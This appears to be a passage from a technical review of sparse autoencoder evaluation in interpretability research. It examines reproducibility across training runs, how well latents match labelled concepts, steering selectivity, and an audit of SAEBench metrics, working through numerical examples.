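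A feature can be easy to explain and still not reappear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and tested how well the description predicted where the latent fires. Shared latents scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One unshared latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest partner in the other SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 and fired on single characters or short fragments inside longer words.

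Among matched pairs, atoms with higher cosine similarity tend to have more similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 1.7 for pairs with a cosine below 0.11 and 8.3 for pairs above 0.58.

### Does agreement show that the features are true?

Song and colleagues argue that PW-MCC can stand in for GT-MCC when the true directions are unknown. They tested this on their synthetic dataset with 16 factors in eight dimensions, using SAEs with 16 latents. The two scores rose and fell together during training and ended at similar values. GT-MCC reached 0.97 for TopK, while for the standard ReLU SAE it peaked at 0.72 and then fell to 0.63.

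The score of 0.63 is no better than chance. Song and colleagues ignore the sign of the cosine, so the best match among 16 random directions in eight dimensions has an average absolute cosine of about 0.68 with a given direction. One-to-one matching lowers this somewhat. The experiment therefore compares a design that recovered almost everything with one that may have recovered almost nothing. It includes no SAEs that agree on the wrong features, so it doesn't test whether agreement reliably indicates that the features are correct.

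For example, if every run learned the absorbed atoms p and (p + c)/√2 from the earlier example instead of p and c, the PW-MCC would be 1, but the GT-MCC would be 0.85. Separate runs could well make the same mistake, since absorption can lower the loss.

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible on GPT-2, but TopK SAEs were far better than ReLU SAEs at recovering planted factors in the test by Tang and colleagues. The two experiments used very different data and sparsity, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, we can't assume that the more reproducible design is also better at recovering the true factors.

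Separate runs can also recover the true features but agree poorly with each other if there are more latents than factors. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on 80 planted factors. The latents matched the planted factors well (GT-MCC 0.95), but agreement between runs was lower (PW-MCC 0.77). They attribute the lower agreement to separate runs developing different latents, several of which may resemble the same factor almost equally well.

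The averages also cover different atoms. GT-MCC uses only the 80 atoms that matched a factor, while PW-MCC uses all 160. If the 80 matched atoms recurred with a cosine of 0.95 and the 80 surplus ones with 0.59, the PW-MCC would be 0.77. PW-MCC can therefore be low even when every factor has a correct and reproducible atom. Listing the individual cosines would show whether this is the case.

Both scores fell when the SAEs had too few latents. SAEs with 80 latents on 800 factors had a GT-MCC of 0.75 and a PW-MCC of 0.60. Chance would account for some of the difference, since each atom is matched against 800 true directions but only 80 atoms in the other SAE. The SAEs may also have recovered different factors from one another.

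*PhysSAE* found low agreement among the three SAEs it trained on each of its equation-solving networks. Matched atoms had an average cosine of only 0.33 to 0.37, while matched random atoms would average nearly 0.3 with 512 atoms in 128 dimensions. Yet some latents closely followed known physical quantities, such as the steepness of a heat profile. The study measured these correlations on only one SAE per network, so it isn't known whether the other two also had such latents. Between 77 and 141 latents were active per input, about as many as there are dimensions, so sparsity can hardly single out one dictionary.

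Features that recur across runs seem to reflect structure that GPT-2 acquired in training, though they could still be mixtures that every run makes in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their autoencoder training on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cut-offs, the share of stable features was large for the trained model but collapsed for the random one. Automatically generated feature descriptions could still score well on the random model, so those scores could not be relied on to detect that its weights were random.

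### Similar atoms with different codes

PW-MCC compares only atoms, but people who use an SAE mostly look at which latents fire. Nelson and colleagues therefore also measure code agreement. They match the latents of two SAEs by their atoms and run the same inputs through both. For each input, they divide the number of latents active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one. The result is 1 if the same latents are active in both and 0 if none are shared.

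For their standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the atoms had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap of active latents (intersection over union) was 0.40. Each SAE activates 40 latents per input, so an overlap of 0.40 means that about 23 are the same and 17 differ. Two random sets of 40 out of 4096 latents would share less than one on average. The codes are thus clearly related, but retraining would change more than 40% of the features listed as active for an input.

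The latents that differ seem to be mostly weak. If all active latents had the same value, 17 differences would produce an error of 0.92 relative to the length of the code, but the measured error was 0.49. A TopK SAE keeps only the 40 largest values, and small differences in the weights can easily change which latents fall just above the cutoff.

An encoder that is too simple could cause such differences even when the dictionaries agree. Nelson and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a sparse code separately for each input. In one synthetic setting, with SAEs that allow negative latents, the atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the overlap between the encoders' codes was only 0.49. The search algorithm raised the overlap to 0.91, so the encoder was the main problem. On Pythia-160M, the search reduced the overlap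 for TopK SAEs from 0.40 to 0.35, so the encoders can't be the main cause there. More likely causes are the remaining differences between the atoms, or combinations of atoms that can replace one another.

Even the stricter rule of Paulo and Belrose can miss a difference in behaviour. Compare an SAE that has the correct features p and c with one that has the absorbed features:

| | Correct SAE | Absorbed SAE | Cosine |
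|---|---|---|---|
| Atom of the first latent | p | (same) p | 1 |
| Encoder weights of the first latent | p | p − c | 0.71 |
| Atom of the second latent | c | (p + c)/√2 | 0.71 |
| Encoder weights of the second latent | c | √2c | 1 |

All four cosines are above 0.7, so both latents count as shared and the two SAEs appear to agree completely. But the word "short" activates both latents in the first SAE and only one in the second. The "starts with S" latent is therefore reliable in the first SAE but has an exception in the second. This example only just passes the cut-off, and a threshold of 0.8 would detect the difference, but many of the features that counted as shared in these studies may have differed by as much.

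### Unstable features in a shared subspace

A feature that doesn't reappear in another run might be noise, or it might belong to a region of activation space that every run finds but divides up differently. In the simple case of the three atoms at 120 degrees with two active latents, separate runs could find the same plane without having any atoms in common.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for such regions in GPT-2. They first checked how much the unstable features matter by switching off random groups of them and measuring the damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features, which removed about 1.6 times as many firings. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage than switching off the stable ones.

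The descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. The unstable features of this SAE therefore seem to mostly concern spelling, punctuation and word fragments. Given only the descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 88% of features as stable or unstable.

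Gerasimov and colleagues measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. It was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable atoms and about 80% for stable ones. The directions that best summarised the unstable atoms of one run also accurately described the unstable atoms of other runs.

This is weaker evidence for a small shared region than the word "subspace" suggests. Sixty percent of 768 dimensions is more than 450. There are also only about a fifth as many unstable atoms as stable ones, and a smaller set of vectors tends to have a lower effective rank. All runs train on the same activations, so their atoms should concentrate in similar directions whether they are stable or not.

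In a second test, a linear classifier learned to tell the unstable atoms of one run from the other atoms, using only their directions. It worked almost equally well on runs it had not seen, with an F1 of about 0.7, compared with less than 0.2 for labelling every atom as unstable. The unstable atoms therefore occupy a recognisable part of the space in every run, even though the individual atoms differ.

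Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect with planted factors. In a 32-dimensional space, they placed 80 factors in random directions and another 20 in a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Sharing a plane is therefore enough to make features unstable, even when the other features in the same SAE are stable.

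The 25% is lower than one would expect if the runs had only chosen different directions within the plane. Three evenly spaced atoms have a cosine of at least 0.7 with 76% of the directions in the plane, and four cover every direction, so a feature that lay in the plane should nearly always have a match. Many of the learned atoms probably pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because they also absorbed pieces of other factors. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can cause instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

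If the explanation is right for some features, it is a mistake to look for individual directions for them. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Every SAE could then find the plane containing the circle, but the runs would have no particular set of atoms in that plane to agree on.

### Reconstruction settles before the features do

An SAE's features can keep changing after its loss has stopped falling. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the atoms of separate runs were then no more alike than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level. Liu scored each atom by its highest cosine similarity with any atom in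 the other run, without one-to-one matching.

Liu found the same order of events on three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. On the largest, agreement between SAEs ended at 4.3 to 4.7 times chance after enough training, even though the SAE widths tested were very different. This suggests that some of the instability of wide SAEs comes from stopping training too early. However, multiples of chance are hard to compare between models. In the arithmetic network, chance is about 0.30, so perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. The Pythia model has 1024 dimensions and a much lower chance level, so 4.5 times chance can still be far from perfect agreement.

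High agreement early in training can also be an artefact. When Liu resampled dead latents, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level for SAEs without resampling. Two runs that reconstruct the same inputs poorly may receive similar new atoms from resampling, before either has learned a useful feature from them.

More training doesn't remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly. This fits the idea that some features would become reproducible with further training, while others have no single solution to converge to.

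*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much training data SAEs need to learn their features. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2b, the table shows the share of features that matched the reference.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
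|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

On most standard tests, SAEs trained with smaller budgets scored almost as well as the reference or differed from it in no consistent direction. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but more than 80% of the BatchTopK features still had no match. An SAE can therefore pass the usual tests long before its individual features are stable.

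Data may not be the only cause of the difference. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each activation only once. These can't both be true at their batch size of 2048, because 5 million activations are enough for only about 2,400 steps, and the reference needs about 244,000. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, the table reflects shorter training as much as less data.

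The comparison may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of three published examples of matched features, the latent had the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one example, 1507 in the other). With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. A shared initialization would also explain why, at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by atoms gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, although the average cosine was only 0.45. SAEs with different seeds might agree even less after the same amount of training.

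### Dictionaries of different sizes

All the comparisons between seeds involve SAEs of equal size. If a network had canonical units, a larger SAE should find the same units as a smaller one, plus those the smaller one missed. Leask and colleagues tested this with two methods, stitching and meta-SAEs.

Stitching moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures how the reconstruction error changes. If the error falls, the new latent represents something the smaller SAE had missed, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same information, and the reconstruction now contains it twice. Suppose the smaller SAE has one latent for "blue" and one for "square", with perpendicular atoms, and reconstructs a blue square as (1, 1). Adding the larger SAE's latent for "blue square" changes the reconstruction to (2, 2). To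 use the new latent, one has to remove the old ones and replace them with latents for all the other blue things and all the other squares as well.

Larger SAEs contained some novel latents, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. The larger SAEs' other latents redivided information that the smaller ones already had, so a larger dictionary is not just the smaller one with additions.

Random seeds complicate this conclusion. If two SAEs of equal size share only 42% of their latents, a latent that is in a large SAE but missing from a smaller one might also be missing from a second large SAE trained with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work on GPT-2, including that of Leask and colleagues, found more than 90% of latents shared between seeds, so size is the more plausible explanation for most of the novel latents in Leask and colleagues' study. But those SAEs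 were smaller and used ReLU, and the same experiment with wide TopK SAEs would need a comparison between seeds as a baseline.

Leask and colleagues also use a cosine of 0.7 to separate the two kinds of latents, and compounds can fall on either side of it. An atom halfway between "blue" and "square" has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it barely counts as known. An atom for "large blue square" has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of its three parts, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three.

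A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the atoms of another SAE instead of on activations. It tests whether single latents break down further by representing each atom as a sparse sum of directions from a smaller set. In the best-known example, a latent for Einstein breaks down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues conclude that the latents of large SAEs can often be broken down into parts that resemble latents found by smaller SAEs.

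The three parts would describe Max Planck equally well, so the atom for Einstein must contain more than these parts if the network distinguishes the two men. The decomposition may also reflect similarity rather than composition. A network could have a separate factor for Einstein and place its direction near that of "scientist" because the two occur in similar texts. A meta-SAE would find the overlap in either case.

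A latent for Einstein that reappears in every training run can still break down into parts, so reproducibility doesn't show that a latent is atomic. Two runs may agree only because they have the same number of latents and therefore stop dividing features at the same level. A meta-SAE also has a chosen width and a random seed, so its units need not be atomic or reproducible either.

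## Do the features match labelled concepts in pretrained language models?

Comparing SAEs with one another requires no labels, but it can't show what a feature represents. To find out, researchers label a set of sentences for a few known concepts and check whether any latent's activations match the labels.

### Four labelled concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* tests SAEs on four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known labels. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences.

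By default, the concepts vary independently. To correlate positive sentiment with science, the researchers oversampled training sentences that combine the two, up to a correlation of 1. The concepts stayed uncorrelated in the test sentences.

The study compared four SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b. Two were the standard ReLU and TopK SAEs. The third, SpADE, activates a latent according to the distance between the model's activation and a learned point. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), learns from the differences between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, the study also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, a randomly initialised SAE, the raw neurons, and linear probes trained on the labels.

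The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, since 41–50% of their latents were active on a typical input. The TopK SAEs kept 128 latents active per input, and their reported sparsity implies about 5000 latents in total on Pythia and 20,000 on Gemma. If the ReLU SAEs were equally wide, more than 2000 latents were active at a time in Pythia's 512 dimensions. Sparsity can't favour one dictionary over another when that many latents are active, so the ReLU results are weak evidence about the much sparser SAEs that people normally use.

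### How well the best latents follow the labels

The four concepts have 11 values in total, such as "science" or "past". Mueller and colleagues used the training sentences to choose the best latent for each value, then scored that latent on the test sentences. They computed the MCC by averaging the correlations within each concept and then across the four concepts.

Probes scored well above all the SAEs until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs were the best of the newly trained SAEs, and the public SAEs did about as well without training on the grammar's sentences. The SSAEs' MCC stayed steady even when positive sentiment and science were completely correlated in training. However, these two values make up only about 15% of the average, so the MCC would barely fall if a method confused just these two. The study's separate plots of the two values are a better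 test.

An SAE can also score below 1 even when one of its latents detects the concept perfectly. Suppose a latent fires on exactly the science sentences, which are a quarter of the total, and its activation on them has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its Pearson correlation with the science label is then only 0.87.

Chance doesn't explain the scores, even though the Gemma SAEs have about 20 times as many latents as there are test sentences. On the training sentences, the best of 20,000 unrelated latents would have a correlation of less than 0.01 with a label. On the test sentences, that same latent's correlation would typically be about 0.03 in absolute value.

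The random SAE is a stricter baseline than noise because its latents respond to the model's activations, which contain the concepts. But the training and test sentences come from the same grammar, with the same templates and vocabulary, so the scores don't show whether a "positive" latent would activate on praise expressed in other words.

The study also reports DCI scores and explicitness, which is high if a simple probe can predict the concepts. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every SAE design, while completeness was relatively low. Most latents that mattered were therefore informative about only one of the four concepts, but each concept was spread over several latents. The scores of probes restricted to a few latents generally levelled off at about 10 latents, but were still improving at 50 on the ReLU SAEs.

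The grammar may explain why ten latents were needed. Most of its word lists have more than ten entries, so an SAE with latents for single words could represent "fantasy" with a latent for "dragon" and others like it. If ten latents divided a domain evenly, each would have a correlation of only 0.28 with it. Completeness would fall much less, to 0.73 for an SAE with 5000 latents, because it reaches zero only when all 5000 matter equally.

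### Changing one concept at a time

These scores suggested that steering with a concept's best latent should not affect the other concepts. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the latent to five times its highest training value. They used a probe on the model's final layer to measure the change in the log-odds of every concept value.

The good correlational scores did not predict independent effects. Steering usually raised the intended concept, but it also changed many unrelated ones. The study measures how specific the steering is by its selectivity, which is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on all values of the other three concepts. The table gives the average selectivity over latents, with the correlation between positive sentiment and science in the training data in brackets.

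| SAE | Pythia-70M (0.1) | Pythia-70M (0.9) | Gemma-2-2b (0.1) | Gemma-2-2b (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

These values look worse than they are because the score divides the intended effect by the sum of seven to nine side effects. A latent that changed every value equally would have a selectivity of about 0.13. At 0.25, the intended effect is about twice the average side effect, and at 0.84 it is nearly seven times as large. Labelling more concepts would lower the score even if the latent stayed the same. The reported scores don't include one for a random direction, so it isn't clear how much selectivity SAE training adds.

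MCC also did not reliably predict which design would steer best. TopK did well on both measures, but SSAEs, whose MCC was similar to or better than TopK's, were less selective in all four columns.

One reason for the mismatch is that MCC measures when a latent fires, which depends on the encoder, while steering adds the latent's atom to the activation. In the earlier example with a tilted atom, the first latent follows its factor perfectly, but its atom points along (1, 0.5), so raising that latent also raises the second factor by half as much.

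The test itself may add side effects. Five times the highest training value is far outside the normal range, and the probe, though accurate on ordinary activations, may be less reliable there. Side effects may also arise because the latents that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the latents that most influenced the probe. These had larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

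They also steered two latents at once. The combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case, so interactions between latents don't explain the side effects. This result is less informative for SSAEs because they work on the final layer, which is also the probe's input. Adding two vectors to a linear probe's input always changes its logits by the sum of their separate effects, so we should expect an R² of 1 there.

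In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite test on vision models, changing the input and observing the latents. They first matched latents to attributes that people had labelled in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. They then used an image-editing model to change one labelled attribute at a time, which should have switched the matched latents on or off.

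An untrained SAE matched the labels better as its dictionary grew, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score from the trained SAE's score. For TopK SAEs on bird images, the corrected match improved up to 2048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. In photographs of everyday scenes, SAEs whose single best latents matched the labels better tended to respond worse when an object was removed. A latent can therefore match a label across a set of photographs because it detects something that usually accompanies the labelled attribute.

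### What eleven labels leave out

The MCC in the grammar study depends on at most 11 latents per SAE, or about 0.2% of the 5000 latents in the Pythia case. It doesn't measure the quality of the others, which might be clean features for other concepts, duplicates or noise.

Even the chosen latents are tested only against the labelled concepts. A latent that responds to science and also to long sentences can have perfect disentanglement if nobody has labelled length. High disentanglement here means that a latent doesn't mix voice, tense, sentiment and domain. These are very different kinds of property, so separating them is probably easier than separating science from medicine.

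A middling correlation is also ambiguous. The following latents fire at a constant strength, and each of the four domains covers a quarter of the sentences:

| The latent fires on | Correlation with "science" |
|---|---|
| All science sentences and no others | 1 |
| Half of the science sentences | 0.65 |
| All science and all news sentences | 0.58 |
| A tenth of the science sentences | 0.28 |

A score of about 0.6 could mean that the network's own category is finer or coarser than the label. It could also mean that the SAE has divided or merged the network's categories incorrectly. Precision and recall can distinguish a latent that is narrower than the label from one that is broader, but they can't show whether the mismatch comes from the SAE or the label.

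### Whose categories?

In the circuit of Joshi and colleagues, voltage V equals current I times resistance R. A latent that tracks V is a correct feature even though V can be calculated from I and R.

The latent's score depends on which quantities have labels. Suppose I and R vary independently by about 20% around their averages. A latent that equals V exactly then has a correlation of 0.70 with each of them. It looks like a mixture of two factors if only I and R have labels, but it matches V perfectly if V has one too. Resistance is a linear function of temperature in this circuit, so a latent that tracks one also has a correlation of 1 with the other, and no correlational score can show which of the two it represents.

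We can't tell from the representation which list of quantities is right, so the choice depends on the task. Temperature and current may be enough to predict overheating, but someone checking the wiring will want voltage.

Language concepts have the same ambiguity. In the grammar study, "science" is a category that the researchers built into the word lists, and Pythia may not represent it as one factor. The linear probes detected every labelled value almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that each value is a single factor, because a linear probe can add up many narrower ones.

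Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined how far concepts and SAE latents differ in Gemma-2-2b. They treated a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. Using 36 public SAEs and 168,964 tokens labelled by their first letters, they looked for the latent that best represents each letter. Among the latents that fire on at least 70% of a letter's tokens, they chose the one that fires on the fewest tokens overall.

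The chosen latent matched its letter in only 5% of cases. Most of the chosen latents were too broad. The one for "b", for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". These broad latents favoured tokens with the letter in second place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learned a similar concept, roughly "the letter near the start". Ordinary testing could easily have missed this, because a rule describing the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

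The 70% rule probably makes the match look worse than it is. A latent that fires on 65% of the "b" tokens and nothing else has an F1 of 0.79, but the rule excludes it in favour of a broader one. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show that the other SAEs lacked a good latent for the letter.

The latents also did not reproduce the hierarchy of the labels. Every token that starts with "tw" also starts with "t", so the latent for "tw" should fire on a subset of the tokens that activate the latent for "t". Only 0.8% of 58,104 such prefix pairs had this relation. In 39% of the pairs, the same latent represented both prefixes. In others, the latent for the longer prefix fell under a different letter's latent, such as "tw" under "w".

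In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) started from the latents instead of the labels. A language model named 11,082 latents of an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B based on passages about clinical trials. A second model used each name to predict which held-out passages the latent fired on. Only 16% of the names passed a strict cut-off. Some of the others may belong to latents whose main meaning is unrelated to medicine, so the low rate doesn't prove that the latents lack a human description.

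The choice of categories can change what counts as an error. In one TopK SAE, Zhang and colleagues found that the latent for "s" missed 682 tokens that start with "s". Another latent, which responds to the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them. This counts as absorption under the first-letter labels, but the "st" latent also fires on "estanding", which doesn't start with "s". Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activated such absorbing latents didn't start with the relevant letter. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that some absorption is an overlap between two of the model's own categories, neither of which contains the other.

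## Which other ways of judging a dictionary have been proposed, and do they work?

A dictionary can be correct, reproducible or useful without being all three, so it matters which of these a test measures. The proposals below range from small fixes to the pairwise scores to tests that don't match latents with factors.

### Adding controls to the existing scores

The most cautious proposal is to keep the scores and add controls. Joshi and colleagues advise researchers to report several scores together with the score of a random encoder, use far more samples than latents, and compare codes of the same width ("matched-dimension controls").

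Several scores are better than one if they fail on different codes. When two factors are strongly correlated, the mixed pair of latents described earlier scores well on MCC and R², but its low DCI-D shows the mixing. The four-latent code whose errors cancel in pairs is harder to detect, because it scores well on all three with a lasso probe.

A matched-dimension control detects this. If we keep only the two latents that the MCC paired with the factors and recompute DCI-D, it falls from 1 to 0.16, because the latents that cancelled the errors are gone. The result is the same whichever of the tied latents the matching selected. But the control also makes a split concept look worse. If a concept is present on 10% of inputs and four latents share it equally, keeping only one of them lowers the R² from 1 to 0.23.

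Comparing an MCC with that of a random encoder only shows whether it is better than chance. A middling MCC far above the chance level can still come from either a concept split evenly across latents or one badly mixed latent.

Reporting every score still leaves some problems, because none of the scores tested met all four requirements. Joshi and colleagues also found that DCI-D dipped for a perfectly clean code when one factor was a function of another, and more data didn't remove the dip. A low DCI-D can therefore come from the choice of labels rather than the code.

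Even with these controls, the scores measure only the recovery of labelled factors. They also depend on the assumption that each factor should have one latent.

### Letting several latents stand for one factor

Group matching drops that assumption. For each factor, we look for the k latents that together predict it best:

Gₖ(yⱼ) = max over groups S of k latents of R²(yⱼ; z_S).

With k = 1, this is the squared correlation of the best single latent. With k = K, it is the ordinary linear R². Values in between allow a limited amount of splitting. For the concept that four latents share equally, the score rises as follows:

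| Latents in the group | Occurrences covered | R² | Correlation with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Using a group of four latents removes the false negative completely, but a group readout can also give high scores to codes that deserve low ones. For example, if two latents are "French plus legal" and "French minus legal", half their sum is "French" and half their difference is "legal text", so groups of two give both factors a perfect score. In general, any invertible linear mixture of d factors scores 1 if a group may contain d latents. An unrestricted readout therefore tests only whether the code has kept the information, which the raw neurons may already contain.

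We could require the groups of latents for different factors to be disjoint. "French" and "legal text" would then get one latent each, and both correlations would drop to 0.71 if the factors are independent and have equal variance. But disjoint groups aren't enough when there are surplus latents. In the code with cancelling errors, one factor is proportional to z₁ + z₄ and the other to z₂ + z₃, so two disjoint groups still predict both factors perfectly.

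A stricter rule requires every latent in a group to respond to its own factor and no other, which separates these examples. The four latents that share the split concept pass because each fires only when the concept is present, so its precision is 1. The latent z₁ fails because it also rises with the second factor. Applying the rule requires labels for every other factor that a latent might respond to, and a full set of these is rarely available for language models.

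Scoring latents in groups also hides absorption. If the "starts with S" latent misses the word "short" and another latent covers it, the two together detect every S word. The code keeps the information, but someone who monitors only the "starts with S" latent will miss "short". Choosing groups also raises the score expected by chance. The best ten of 16,384 unrelated latents would explain about 13% of a factor's variance on 1000 inputs, so researchers should choose the group on one set of inputs and score it on another.

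DCI-ES, an extension of DCI, includes similar checks in its scores. *From Isolation to Entanglement* uses the three DCI scores and explicitness, which depends on the area under a probe's loss-capacity curve. The paper links combinations of these four scores to the standard classes of identifiability. If informativeness and explicitness are both 1, the code matches the factors up to an invertible linear map. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, it matches them up to order and a separate function for each factor. If all four scores are 1, it matches them up to order and sign.

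For a concept that four of 16,384 latents share equally, every score is 1 except completeness, which is 0.86. An even split over r of K latents gives r = K^(1−C), so we can convert completeness C back into a number of latents. This number is easier to interpret than C, because a completeness of 0.86 sounds nearly perfect but means four latents here and would mean about seven in an SAE with a million. Disentanglement distinguishes splitting from mixing, but codes with cancelling errors can still get misleading disentanglement scores.

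Probes restricted to k latents, like those in the grammar study, give a more direct count. Both methods test a weaker form of recovery than MCC does. They can show that the code keeps a factor separate from the others, but not that the factor can be read from a single latent. The corresponding test of reproducibility compares the subspaces that groups of atoms span in different training runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for unstable features.

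### The SAEBench tasks

SAEBench tests what people can do with the latents, which avoids the question of true factors. Its sparse probing test runs labelled texts through the SAE and ranks the latents by how strongly their values differ between two classes, such as French and other languages. It then trains a logistic regression on the top one, two or five latents and reports the accuracy on new texts. The default version uses five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the strength of the probe's L1 penalty by cross-validation.

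Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether switching off a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier:

1. Choose a target, such as profession, and a spurious attribute, such as gender.
2. Train a probe for the profession on texts in which the two always coincide, for instance male doctors and female nurses. The probe can then use either attribute.
3. Find the N latents whose average values differ most between the genders, and switch them off.
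4. Test the probe on texts in which profession and gender are independent.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that step 3 restores. If the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced texts is 60% before the intervention and 70% after it, and a probe trained on unbiased data reaches 90%, SCR is 10/30, or 0.33.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an intervention affects only one of several similar classes. The benchmark trains a separate probe for each of four professions. For each profession, it switches off the N latents whose removal harms that profession's probe most, then takes the drop in that probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the intended probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5, the difference is 0.15. The score is the average of these differences over the four professions.

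Automated interpretation measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. RAVEL tests whether changing latents can edit one fact without disturbing others. For example, a successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken there. RAVEL's main score averages the success of the intended change with the preservation of the other attributes.

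### An audit of the benchmark

Chanin audited these tests in May 2026. To measure reliability, he ran each test five times with different seeds on the same public SAE for Gemma-2-2b. He then calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ, with one run each, to be significant at the 95% level. To check validity, he computed the tests' rank correlations with GT-MCC across 35 SAEs trained on the planted factors of SynthSAEBench. He also followed four SAEs on Gemma through training to see whether their scores improved.

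| Test | Score of the public SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with GT-MCC | Trend during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | not tested | up |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | up |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 | not testable | up |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.706 | 0.004 | not testable | up |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.65 | down for 2 of 4 SAEs |
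| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 | down |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 | up |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.039 | 0.60 | down |

At its standard setting of ten latents, TPP needs a difference larger than the score itself. The score improves with training only at ten latents and tracks GT-MCC only at 500, so neither setting in the table passes both of the other tests. TPP also tracked GT-MCC better on planted factors too rare for the SAE to have learned (0.42 at ten latents) than on those it should have learned.

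When SCR removed ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true directions and the true factor values, though SCR at this setting otherwise looks acceptable. This is probably because SCR always removes the same number of latents. If the spurious attribute has one clean latent, removing that latent is enough, and removing more can only do damage. This would also explain why better dictionaries scored worse when SCR removed 500 latents.

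Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP. He considers sae-probes the most reliable test because it uses many datasets and cross-validation. He also recommends reporting sparse probing, automated interpretation, RAVEL's main score and the usual reconstruction measures. The two parts of RAVEL each varied by nearly 0.02 between seeds, while their average varied by only 0.001, so a seed that produced stronger edits must also have disturbed more of the other attributes.

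The audit's trend test assumes that more training yields a better SAE. This is plausible, since agreement between runs also rises during training, but it may not hold for every purpose. Training lowers the loss, and absorption can lower the loss too, so training may increase absorption and make features harder to intervene on. In that case, a declining score could be correct. The result for the perfect SAE is stronger evidence against SCR because it doesn't depend on this assumption.

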